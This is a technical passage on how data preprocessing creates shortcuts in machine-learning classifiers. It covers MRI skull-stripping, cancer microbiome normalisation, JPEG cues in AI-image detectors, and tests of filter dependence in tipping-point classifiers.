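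Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, investigated this by deleting information from the scans. They prepared scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large public collection, in eight versions: the whole head, the skull-stripped brain, and binarised copies of each at three brightness thresholds. Binarising turns every point above the threshold white and every other point black, which removes most of the contrast within the tissue but keeps the outlines. They then trained the same network design from scratch on each version.

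Accuracy was similar across the versions, even where binarising had removed most of the contrast within the tissue, so the fine shades of grey were not needed to reach it. The researchers concluded that the networks relied mainly on the brain's volume and outline, and that skull-stripping had helped to provide the outline. Their preprint, *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025), is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.

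Similar scores alone don't prove this, because a network trained on ordinary stripped scans might use the grey tones even if another network scores similarly without them. The researchers therefore made heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. The heatmaps highlighted the brain's contours, which supports their conclusion.

It is debatable whether the outline is an artifact. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, so a smaller outline is a real sign of the disease and will still help to separate patients from healthy people in another hospital. But ageing and other diseases also shrink the brain, so a network that relies on volume could do badly in a clinic that needs to distinguish Alzheimer's from these other causes. Whether volume counts as a shortcut in the formal sense therefore depends on where the classifier will be used.

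The exact position of the outline does depend on the preparation. If we treat a brain of 1.2 litres as a sphere, moving its edge inwards by one millimetre removes about 4.5% of its volume. A stripping program that cuts slightly closer on one hospital's scans could therefore make healthy brains there look shrunken. A volume cut-off learned at another hospital would then be wrong, like the toy classifier's threshold after a change of filter. The program might also make different errors on shrunken brains than on healthy ones, and then the artifact would vary with the label. Comparing the eight versions can't separate that possibility from real shrinkage.

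### A shrimp virus that marked a tumour

Preprocessing the brain scans exposed a sign of disease that was already there, whereas a preprocessing step in cancer research produced a signal from counts that were almost all zero.

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) looked for traces of microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. They took the reads (short fragments of sequence) that had not matched the human genome, compared them with about 60,000 microbial genomes, and counted the matches for each genus, which gave a table of 17,625 samples by 1,993 genera. They reported distinctive microbial signatures for 32 of 33 cancer types, and most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

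A classifier can be highly accurate for a rare cancer without detecting a single case. Adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal glands, made up only 79 of the 18,116 samples in the collection, so a classifier that always ruled it out would be right 99.6% of the time. But the classifier for this cancer also found about 96% of the cases, which it couldn't have done by always ruling the cancer out.

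Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, identified two faults, one of which was that many supposedly microbial reads were human. Some bacterial genomes in the database contained stray human DNA, and the database did not include the human genome, so leftover human reads matched bacteria. In 156 bladder samples, the average *Streptococcus* count was 560,000 reads in the original table and 36 in the reanalysis.

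The other fault arose when the original team normalised the counts. Several centres had sequenced the samples, and each left technical differences in the data. To remove these, the team used two methods in succession. The first, called Voom, puts counts on a logarithmic scale. In its standard form, it converts a count c in a sample with N reads to

log₂[ 10⁶ × (c + 0.5) / (N + 1) ]

A count of zero therefore becomes −1 in a sample of one million reads and −3 in a sample of four million. This does little harm in the data Voom was designed for, which measure gene activity in one organism and include some reads for most genes, but 60% of the entries in the microbial table were zero.

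The second method, SNM (supervised normalisation), estimates the effects of technical variables such as the sequencing centre and adjusts the values accordingly. If the centres handled different cancers, this adjustment can mark samples by cancer type. Suppose every zero has become 3.085, and SNM then subtracts 0.006 from the values in every sample from one centre. If that centre supplied all the samples of one cancer and no others, the value 3.079 identifies that cancer perfectly. In the real collection, ten tumour types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina, according to *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

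Gihawi and colleagues' clearest published example is *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans. It was the most important feature in one version of the classifier for adrenocortical carcinoma. In the raw table, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from this genus, and the remaining sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore find 90% of these cancers by flagging every sample at or below that value. About half of the flagged samples would be adrenocortical carcinomas, although the virus was absent from all the flagged samples.

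In an earlier reply, the original team had dismissed a difference of 0.006 in the normalised values as insignificant. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) points out that the algorithms did not need large differences to build a rule. A cut-off separates two groups as well when the gap is 0.006 as when it is 6, provided that few samples fall on the wrong side. The original team had also repeated samples of rare cancers during training to balance the classes, up to about 230 times for adrenocortical carcinoma, which increased the classifiers' exposure to any such difference.

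The same problem appeared in telling tumours from normal tissue. All 906 head and neck samples had zero reads for the virus genus *Mulikevirus*. After normalisation, the 70 normal samples had lower values for this genus than nearly all the tumours, and it became the top feature for separating them.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether classifiers for many cancer types could work from such marks alone. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, and replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values. They used the original team's code to train a classifier on these data for each of 32 cancer types. The median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90, and 14 of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the originals by area under the curve.

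A classifier can't distinguish samples using a table of zeros, so all of that performance must have come from the normalisation. The experiment doesn't show how much the original classifiers relied on the same artefacts, because their data also contained genera with real counts. The critics also acknowledge that they don't know exactly where the normalisation went wrong.

### What the original team answered

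The original team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They stressed that cancer type was never an input to the normalisation. They also trained separate classifiers on raw and on normalised counts within each of seven sequencing centres. The two sets performed equally well and favoured similar genera, which the team took as evidence that normalisation had not created the signal.

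This comparison is useful, but it is a weak test of the main suspicion. A mark that identifies the centre can't help a classifier separate cancers when every sample comes from the same centre. The problem would appear only when a classifier trains on samples from several centres together, as the original classifiers did. The comparison could still reveal marks that came from the hospital where each sample originated, which was another variable in the correction. It doesn't explain how classifiers could succeed on counts that had all been zero.

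Sepich-Poore and colleagues concede that cancer types were unevenly spread across sequencing centres and hospitals, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced information about the cancer type, but they consider the practical effect minimal. They also dispute the extent of the contamination, having found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their database. But even a few contaminated genomes can match many human reads. In one bladder sample that Gihawi and colleagues examined closely, 98% of the reads that matched *Streptococcus* genomes also matched human DNA.

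The team then repeated the analysis after removing human reads much more strictly and cleaning the database. Cancer types still differed within every sequencing centre. When all the fully sequenced tumours were combined, classifiers distinguished pairs of cancer types with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.95. This reanalysis is the best part of the team's defence because it doesn't depend on the disputed table. However, the combined analysis still corrected for sequencing centre, using a different method. Differences in raw data from a single centre could also still reflect contamination at particular hospitals.

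*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert review confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, accepted that the retraction was warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true.

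By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, on predicting cancer outcomes, after an updated analysis failed to reproduce its results. Zhu and colleagues note, however, that human papillomavirus, an established cause of cervical cancer, remained the most abundant microbe in cervical tumours after a reanalysis with better methods. The reanalyses therefore undermine the near-perfect signatures but not the idea that some tumours contain informative microbes.

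### Detectors that recognised JPEG files

People who build detectors of AI-generated images usually get their real and generated examples from different places. Real photographs online are mostly JPEG files. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off fine detail in each, which leaves faint traces that viewers rarely notice. Researchers who generate images themselves often save them as PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly.

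Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found differences in compression between real and generated images in many datasets, and studied one of the largest, GenImage, in detail. Its real photographs were JPEG files, mostly saved at a quality setting of 96 out of 100. Its generated images, from eight programs, were uncompressed. When the researchers compressed the generated test images, ResNet50, a standard network, began to classify them as real. Even light compression, at a quality of 95, lowered its average accuracy to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

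The loss of genuine traces of the image generator during compression could explain at most part of this result, because a test on photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces, also showed an effect of compression. A detector trained on images from the program Midjourney recognised 80% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 95% after compression at a quality of 95, and all of them at a quality of 60. Compression had removed detail from the photographs and added only artifacts, so the detector was using those artifacts as evidence that a picture was real.

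Image size also helped detectors distinguish generated images from real photographs. Each generator produced square images of a single size, between 128 and 1,024 pixels across depending on the generator, while the real photographs varied in size and were typically about 450 pixels across. The detectors resized every image to 224 pixels across before classifying it. This step was the same for all images but altered them by different amounts, so the traces of resizing could indicate the original size. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated images they had trained on.

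Grommelt and colleagues then kept only the real training photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the generated images to match. In another experiment, they also matched image sizes, which was practical only for the three generators that produced images 512 pixels across. The table gives average accuracy across generators for detectors trained on the original data and on the matched data. Swin-T is a newer type of network.

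| What the researchers matched, and the test | Original training data | Matched training data |
|---|---|---|
| Compression; ResNet50 on test images at quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Compression; ResNet50 on test images at quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Compression; ResNet50 on test images at quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Compression and size; ResNet50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Compression and size; Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

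The gains of about 11 points in the last two rows came even though the training data shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. They were also somewhat surprising, because the difference in compression was present throughout GenImage, and a detector that relied on it might have been expected to work well across generators. The researchers suggest that without this easy clue, the network had to learn traces of image generation that different programs share. They also point out that some generators learn to imitate JPEG artifacts from their training photographs. A detector might then learn to distinguish real compression artifacts from one program's imitations, which wouldn't help with another program.

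Accuracy fell in some cases. Detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The shared size had probably inflated their original score. The comparison in the last two rows isn't fully even, because the researchers compressed test images that weren't already compressed for the matched detectors only. This probably doesn't explain the gains, since the original detectors did much worse on compressed images.

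Later studies have chosen their data with this problem in mind. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) used a test collection in which both real and generated images were uncompressed, so detectors couldn't rely on JPEG artifacts. It also used images generated from descriptions of real ones, because the subject of a picture can be a clue too. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) sampled both kinds of image from social networks, where detectors would have to work. That makes the test more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that real and generated images were processed the same way before someone posted them.

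Matching compression and size can leave other differences between the real and generated images. The real photographs in GenImage came from the ImageNet collection, while Stable Diffusion was trained on another collection, LAION. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector could learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections.

### Camera traces in general-purpose models

Compression predicted the label in GenImage, so a detector trained on it could improve its training accuracy by learning to recognize compression. Many image classifiers now start from an encoder, a large network already trained for general use. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar pictures similar embeddings. CLIP, for example, learned from pictures paired with their captions. One might expect such an encoder to capture the subject of a photograph and ignore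 how the file was saved.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders. They processed each image in one of several ways, passed it through an unmodified encoder, and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the embedding. They used six levels of JPEG compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing. With the best encoders, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on each of these, compared with 17% expected by chance for compression and 33% for sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected by chance.

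Camera traces were weaker but still present. The researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, with the camera information stored in each file. A classifier might identify a camera from what people tend to photograph with it, so they covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a thin border. From this border, a classifier could predict the camera's manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy using any of the encoders trained on pictures and captions, and with more than 30% using some of them. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would give 11%.

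Traces of processing stored in an image's embedding are harmless if a classifier never relies on them. To see when they altered predictions, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar embeddings, and varied which training images had been processed in the same way as the test image. As an invented example, suppose that a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.60 to another cat and 0.55 to a dog, and that having the same compression adds 0.10. If only the dog photograph shares the test image's compression, its similarity rises to 0.65, making it the closer match.

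| Training images with the same compression as the test image | Similarity to the cat | Similarity to the dog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 | 0.65 | Cat |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.55 | Cat |
| The cat only | 0.70 | 0.55 | Cat |
| The dog only | 0.60 | 0.65 | Dog |

Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when all the training images were processed differently from the test image than when they were all processed the same way. Random processing also did little harm. But for some encoders, accuracy changed substantially when the test image shared its processing with only the training images of the right class, or only those of the wrong classes. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Interpolation mostly had very little effect.

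The researchers had to build a separate training set for each test image to create these extreme conditions, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary users would see such errors. The results do show that an encoder can tolerate a change in processing and still give wrong answers when the processing is linked to the class. By contrast, a change of filter alone altered the tipping-point classifier's answer. One reason may be that comparing similarities depends on their order, which a shift common to all the training images can leave unchanged, whereas a shift can move a value across a fixed threshold.

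A test with real cameras gave a similar result. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching one among many others. Every encoder did worse when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the given one. For one encoder, the share of correct matches fell from nearly 100% to below 85%, although the subjects had not changed.

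Encoders trained on pictures and captions were the most sensitive to processing traces. Those trained on pictures alone were generally the least sensitive, perhaps because their training included heavy random changes to colour and shape, which make a network less likely to depend on such small traces. To test this, the researchers trained a caption-based model with and without these changes, and found less information about processing in the version trained with them. They couldn't establish the cause in the large commercial models, whose training data and methods are often private.

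They also suggest that sensitivity to these traces may explain why CLIP-like models are good at detecting AI-generated images. If so, traces that mislead one classifier could help another, and a detector built on such an encoder could easily use the compression differences in a dataset like GenImage.

### How each step became linked to the label

In GenImage, real and generated images were prepared differently, so compression predicted whether an image was real. A detector could learn this clue without using any evidence of image generation, and the clue disappears when someone saves a generated image as a JPEG. The most harmful set-ups in Ramos and colleagues' experiments deliberately created the same kind of link between preprocessing and class.

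The cancer normalisation used the labels only indirectly. It did not receive the cancer type, but it used the sequencing centre and hospital, which partly indicated the cancer type. The original team's later correction method received the sample type (tumour, blood or normal tissue). This is the label when the task is to tell tumours from normal tissue, but not when it is to tell one cancer from another.

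Skull-stripping was the same for patients and healthy people, just as the Lowess filter was the same for null and forced series and the high-pass filter was the same for EEG trials. These steps can't add information about the class, but they can change which features a network learns most easily.

Which category a step falls into depends on the dataset as well as the step. Resizing every image to 224 pixels was a uniform rule, but it left different traces in real and generated images because their original sizes differed. JPEG compression would have been a uniform step in GenImage if it had been applied equally to both classes.

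## Which tests reveal dependence on preprocessing, and what does each prove?

Researchers can test whether a trained classifier depends on preprocessing, without knowing how it works internally, by preparing the same raw data in different ways and comparing its predictions. Some tests take minutes on an existing network, while others require training new ones. A classifier can also pass a test for the wrong reason, so it is important to know what each result rules out.

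### Series with no tipping point

The easiest test uses known negatives, which here are simulated series that are not approaching a tipping point. The researcher prepares each of several hundred series in every way that future users might, then counts the false alarms for each preparation. If the false alarm rate changes with the preparation, the classifier depends on the preparation.

The researcher should apply every preprocessing method to each raw series, as in Dablander and Bury's letter, and count the series whose predicted class changes. Using the same series for every method keeps chance differences between series from affecting the comparison. The number of series limits how small a rate the test can detect. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 100 series could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of raising none. With 1,000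 series, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

AR(1) series with a range of autocorrelations are a good start, but they have no trend, so they can't reveal errors caused by incomplete detrending. The set should also include systems that drift without tipping, either linearly or along a curve, and systems in which only the external noise grows stronger.

The preparations should include the default settings of common software, since many users will keep them. EWSmethods' *Detrend Time Series*, a help page for an R package, lists straight-line fitting, local regression, a Gaussian filter and differencing. Its local regression fits second-degree curves with a span of 0.25 by default. aeon's *Smoothing time series*, a guide to a Python toolkit, describes a Lowess filter with a default span of 0.1, half the span that Bury and colleagues used for training. Someone who detrends with "local regression"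 may therefore give the classifier quite different residuals depending on the package.

A useless classifier can pass this test by never predicting a tipping point. The scaled version of EWSNet almost never predicted one on the yearly lake data.

### Swapping the filter

The filter-swap test therefore adds forced series and runs both groups through each filter, so it can reveal missed tipping points as well as false alarms.

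When a test changes the filter, everything else should stay the same, but later steps use the filter's output. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* filtered each series, replaced up to 250 points at its start with zeros, and then divided the rest by their average absolute value. The number of zeros is easy to hold fixed, but the divisor depends on what the filter left. For the AR(1) process with ρ = 0.98, the ideal filter described earlier removed about four-fifths of the variance. Without filtering, the divisor would be more than twice as large, and the fast fluctuations would end up less than half as tall. A researcher can run the test twice, once recomputing the divisor, as a user would, and once keeping the divisor from the training filter. Any difference between the two runs comes from the scaling.

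The choice of score matters too, because a classifier can have an excellent ROC curve and still raise an alarm on every null series. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), an audit of news classifiers, shows how to separate poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. Verma trained classifiers to tell real articles from fake ones on some topics and tested them on others. The main classifier's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81. But the new topics had a different balance of real and fake articles, which affects F1 even if the classifier ranks articles just as well. When Verma resampled the test articles to match the balance in the reference data, F1 recovered to 0.94. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. So roughly three-quarters of the fall in F1 came from the class balance and a badly placed threshold, and the rest came from a real loss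 of ability to separate the classes.

For a filter swap, the researcher can keep the class balance fixed and report three results for each filter:

- the area under the ROC curve
- false alarms and misses at the threshold that users will apply
- false alarms and misses after choosing a new threshold for that filter

If only the second result is bad, the classifier still ranks the series correctly, but its threshold is in the wrong place. If the area under the curve also falls, either the classifier has lost some of its ability to separate the classes or the new filter has removed evidence that any classifier would need. Testing a single trained network can't distinguish between these two explanations.

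### The full grid

To separate those possibilities, the researcher trains a network on data from each filter and tests every network on data from every filter. If the results are put in a table with one row per training filter and one column per test filter, the networks in each column can be compared on the same test data. Suppose a network trained on Lowess residuals has an area of 0.92 on new Lowess residuals and 0.80 on data from a much stronger filter. If a network trained on the stronger filter reaches only 0.81 on that same data, almost all of the loss comes from evidence the stronger filter removed. If it reaches 0.90, most of the loss comes from the mismatch between the training and test filters.

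We can calculate the grid for the toy classifier from earlier, which measures the share of variance in waves longer than 100 points. If we set the threshold halfway between the two classes' average shares, it is 20% for unfiltered data, 8% for the Gaussian filter and 1.9% for Lowess.

| Training data | Tested on unfiltered series | Tested after Gaussian, bandwidth 0.20 | Tested after Lowess, span 0.20 |
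|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Correct | Misses tipping points | Misses tipping points |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 0.20 | Correct | Correct | Misses tipping points |
| Lowess, span 0.20 | False alarms | Borderline false alarms | Correct |

Training on a strong filter and testing on a weaker one produces false alarms, and the reverse produces misses. A researcher who tested only the bottom row would think that a filter mismatch always causes false alarms.

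Grids like this are already used for other changes in the data. In *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024) studied systems that tip because conditions change too fast for them to keep up, even though no steady state loses its stability. They trained networks on simulations with one rate of change, tested them at other rates, and compared them with networks trained on all the rates. For two of the three simulated systems, both kinds of network gave similar results. For the third, an oscillating system, accuracy was high mainly near the training rate. Adding simulations of the other two systems to the training data improved accuracy considerably.

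A filter grid should also include a network trained on all the filters together. The grid takes a lot of compute, since five training sets with twenty networks each, as in the original tipping-point classifier, would mean training 100 networks. It also shows only which combinations fail, not which feature of the residuals causes the failure.

### Separating strength from shape

The Lowess and Gaussian filters in the letter had the same nominal width of 0.20, but the Gaussian filter was actually nearly twice as wide. Such mismatches are common because each library has its own convention. For example, the Python package xsdba offers local regression with Gaussian weights, and its span is the width that contains 95% of the Gaussian's area. A span of 0.20 on 500 points gives a standard deviation of about 26 points, compared with about 37 for a bandwidth of 0.20 in ewstools. Bury (2023) notes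 that ewstools takes its detrending methods from two other libraries, so even its own two filters need separate checks.

A better comparison matches filters on their cut-off, the wavelength at which they halve a wave's height. For a 500-point series, the transfer functions give two matched pairs. The percentages are the average share of variance left in waves longer than 100 points when ρ = 0.5.

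| Filter | Halves waves of about 106 points | Halves waves of about 198 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lowess | Span 0.20 (0.4%) | Span 0.37 (2.3%) |
| Gaussian | Bandwidth 0.11 (0.5%) | Bandwidth 0.20 (2.0%) |

The letter's main comparison was between the top-left and bottom-right entries, which differ in both filter strength and filter shape. Including the other two entries would separate these effects. The classifier depends on the filter's strength if its output changes across a row, and on something else about the filter if its output changes within a column.

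A full sweep repeats this test at many filter widths. A gradual rise in false alarms as the filter weakens would suggest that the classifier measures slow variation on a scale learned from one filter. A sharp peak in accuracy at exactly the training width would be more suspicious.

Matching the two filters is never complete. The narrower Gaussian filter leaves waves of 50 points at 96% of their height, while Lowess raises them to 108%, and the filters still treat the ends of a series differently. A researcher can test the effect of the ends separately by replacing the first and last tenth of the residuals with zeros, which would remove most of the end distortions. Half of the networks in the original classifier were trained on series with zeros at both ends, so the altered series would resemble their training data. The zeros would also replace the last stretch before a possible tipping point,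 so this check works best on null series.

### Can another classifier name the filter?

A second classifier, trained to identify the filter from the residuals, can test whether they carry a recognisable filter signature. The researcher runs the same null series through each filter and labels each residual series with the filter's name. Using only null series prevents this classifier from relying on differences between the original classes.

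With the letter's settings, a probe can easily identify the filter. For ρ = 0.5, the Gaussian residuals have about thirteen times as much variance as the Lowess residuals at wavelengths of 500 points, and about three times as much at 100 points. If we treat the waves as independent and ignore edge effects, an ideal probe could identify the filter correctly at least 93% of the time from the five slowest waves in a 500-point series. In the matched pair with a cut-off of 106 points, those waves have almost the same amplitudes, so a probe would have to rely on subtler differences.

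High accuracy at this stage shows only that the signature is in the data. The next step is to feed the residuals through the tipping-point classifier, record the activity of its neurons just before the output, and train a simple probe on those numbers. If a probe can identify the filter from the raw residuals but performs at chance on the recorded activity, the network has probably discarded that information. This isn't conclusive, because a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

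If the probe succeeds, the network has kept information about the filter but might not use it. Ramos and colleagues' image encoders also kept traces of compression, which did little harm unless the compression was linked to the class. A researcher can test for use directly by altering the neurons' activity so that the probe fails, then checking whether the predicted class changes. But this may also remove some evidence of a tipping point, because slow variation is relevant to both the filter and the tipping point.

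### Predicting the class without the phenomenon

A more basic check gives a classifier only a description of how each example was prepared. Verma did this with a popular collection of about 45,000 news articles, in which real and fake articles had no subject labels in common. A classifier given only the subject label separated real from fake articles with a perfect F1 score of 1.000.

For time series, the description of each record could include the laboratory, filter, sampling rate, original length, number of missing values and where the record was cut. If these predict the class better than chance, a network trained on the data may be able to infer and use them. The test takes very little work, and it would quickly reveal whether two laboratories had supplied different classes and used different filters.

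But a description includes only what someone recorded. After Verma removed the subject labels, the duplicate articles and the name of the news agency that appeared in 99% of the real articles, the F1 score fell by only about one point. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left a score of 0.93, because the articles also differed in general style. The classifiers then did little better than chance on another collection of true and false claims.

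A few simple measurements can catch some of what a description misses. For example, *Optimal sampling of spatial patterns improves deep learning-based early warning signals* found in a preliminary check that the jumps between snapshots revealed the class.

The destroyed-signal control goes further. It removes the phenomenon from the raw data, leaves every preparation step in place, and trains a new classifier on the result. In the tipping-point library, a researcher could proceed as follows:

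1. Take each simulated series and separate its moving steady state from its fluctuations.
2. Replace the fluctuations with an AR(1) process whose ρ stays fixed, drawing ρ from the same range for every class.
3. Add the steady state back, cut the series where the original was cut, apply the Lowess filter, and scale the residuals.
4. Train a new classifier on the original class labels and test it on held-out series.

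Once slowing down has been removed from the data, a classifier that used only slowing down would score about 25% on four equally common classes. On 5,000 test series the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, so even 27% would suggest that the classifier was using another clue. The researcher could then remove the moving steady state and repeat the test. If accuracy fell to chance, the clue came from the trend. If accuracy stayed above chance, the researcher could next test whether the clue came from where the program cut each series.

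The replacement has to happen before the filtering. Shuffling the values of a finished residual series would destroy the correlations that the filter created along with those from the system, so the result would provide no evidence about the filter.

A surviving clue isn't always an error. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing near water, from those introduced when a dataset is collected. The steepening decline before a fold is a real correlation, even if it is a poor guide to whether another drifting system will tip. But when a series is cut too late and includes the start of the jump, that clue was introduced by making the dataset.

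This control can miss many cases of dependence on preprocessing. If the researcher removes every difference between the classes and applies the same filter to all of them, no classifier can beat chance, so a network with a misplaced threshold will pass. If a new classifier does well, this proves that the preparation contains information about the class, but not that the original network used it. The same doubt remained after Gihawi and colleagues trained accurate cancer classifiers on counts that had all been zero before preprocessing.

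### Editing one feature at a time

A researcher can test whether a trained network uses a feature by changing only that feature in an example. Heart patients often have pacemakers, for instance, so a classifier might learn to recognise the device instead of the disease. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to add or remove a pacemaker in a chest X-ray while trying to preserve the patient's anatomy. If removing the pacemaker lowers the classifier's confidence in heart disease, the device was contributing to the prediction.

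Editing out the pacemaker gives stronger evidence than comparing accuracy on patients with and without one, because those two groups differ in other ways. With an edit, each patient is compared with an altered version of the same patient. However, the generator may also remove a little of the disease, so the test depends on how well the generator edits.

Filters allow much cleaner edits because the researcher has the raw series. Write T_L for the trend that Lowess estimates and T_G for the trend from the Gaussian filter. If r_L is the Lowess residual, then

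edited series = r_L + λ(T_L − T_G)

is the Lowess residual at λ = 0 and the Gaussian residual at λ = 1. Moving λ gradually from 0 to 1 shows how much of the change the classifier tolerates. The researcher can also restrict the edit to waves longer than 100 points, or to the first and last 50 points, to see which part changes the answer. Each edited series then goes through the usual scaling.

Simulations also let the researcher isolate the distortion that the filter causes at the end of a series. The researcher runs a null simulation for 50 extra steps, filters the longer series, and then cuts off the extra points. The remaining raw values are unchanged, but the filter had neighbours on both sides of the last one. If the classifier's answer changes, the end distortion is responsible. The longer series also changes the number of neighbours the filter uses, which causes small differences elsewhere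 unless the researcher adjusts the span.

An edit may produce a series that no standard filter would, particularly when it affects only some waves. The classifier might then react to the unnatural combination, as it might to an adversarial perturbation. For this reason, Weng and colleagues require their edited images to look realistic. A smooth response as λ increases is easier to trust than a sudden reversal at one value.

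They also describe checking an editing test on classifiers trained on deliberately biased data. In their three training sets, 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the target label also contain the suspected shortcut. The edit should have the largest effect on the classifier trained on the 100% set. A researcher could do the same for filters by smoothing 100%, 75% or 50% of the forced series with a Gaussian filter and the rest with Lowess, and reversing the proportions for the null series. If the test can't detect the dependence at 100%, a negative result on another network doesn't show that the network is free of it.

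### What relevance maps can show

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a neuron's score among that neuron's inputs according to their contributions, until every point in the original series has a score.

Huang and colleagues applied it to their networks for rate-induced tipping, each trained for a different lead time (the number of steps between the end of the input and the tipping). At every lead time, the scores peaked near the end of the series, so the latest values mattered most. In the simplest of the three systems, a second peak appeared between 100 and 50 steps before tipping, for lead times of 0, 30 and 50 steps. This second peak was absent in series that didn't tip. Further analysis linked it to when the outside conditions were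 pushing the system fastest, which makes physical sense.

The researchers acknowledge that their maps showed where this early sign was but not much about what it was. That limitation is serious for a classifier trained on filtered data. Three things occur in the last tenth of a Lowess residual: the last stage of slowing down, any leftover trend, and the filter's one-sided fit at the end of the series. A peak there could mean that the network uses any of them.

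A map over time can also miss slow waves. A wave 200 points long covers 40% of a 500-point series, so its contribution may be spread too thinly to form a peak. A map by frequency band is more useful here. The researcher splits the residual series into bands by wavelength, removes one band at a time, and records how much the predicted probabilities change. Testing wavelengths of more than 100 points, 40 to 100 points, and less than 40 points would separate the range where the two filters in the letter differ most from the range where they barely differ.

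If removing the slowest band turns a false alarm into the right answer, slow variation caused the alarm. But slow variation is also a real sign of critical slowing down, so the map can't show whether the network has learned something valid. It can only identify a band that the researcher should then edit or vary in training. Weng and colleagues add that explanations can be unstable and that many different ones may fit the same prediction, so it is sensible to repeat the analysis with another method and with separately trained networks.

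### What Dablander and Bury's experiment proves

The letter swapped the filter on known negatives, and this test proves that the classifier isn't invariant to the filter. One series whose answer changes is enough, because an invariant classifier would give the same answer with either filter. The number of series matters only for estimating how often the answer changes.

The experiment can't identify the cause. The network may apply a threshold that is right only for Lowess residuals, or it may respond arbitrarily to slow waves that were almost absent from training. It may also have learned to recognise marks particular to Lowess, such as its end distortions, and treat series without them differently. In their reply, Bauch and Anand offer both learned marks and unfamiliar input as explanations.

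The matched filters would help. The table gives invented false-alarm rates for networks trained on Lowess residuals with a span of 0.20. For arbitrary responses, it gives the range across networks with different random starting weights.

| Preparation of the null series | Misplaced threshold | Learned marks of Lowess | Arbitrary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowess, span 0.20 | 5% | 5% | 4–6% |
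| Gaussian, bandwidth 0.11 | 6% | 60% | 4–15% |
| Lowess, span 0.37 | 55% | 10% | 2–65% |
| None | 95% | 60% | 0–100% |

If the threshold is misplaced, the filter's strength matters most, and networks trained from different starting weights should make similar mistakes. If the network relies on marks left by the Lowess filter, a Gaussian filter of the same strength should still cause mistakes, while a weaker Lowess filter should cause far fewer. If the responses are arbitrary, the networks should disagree about the same series.

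The letter reported results for the averaged classifier, but a researcher could run its twenty networks separately without retraining them. If nearly all of them made the same mistake on the unfiltered series, random starting weights would be an unlikely cause. Dablander and Bury also varied the span and bandwidth, so some of their results may be close to the matched pairs.

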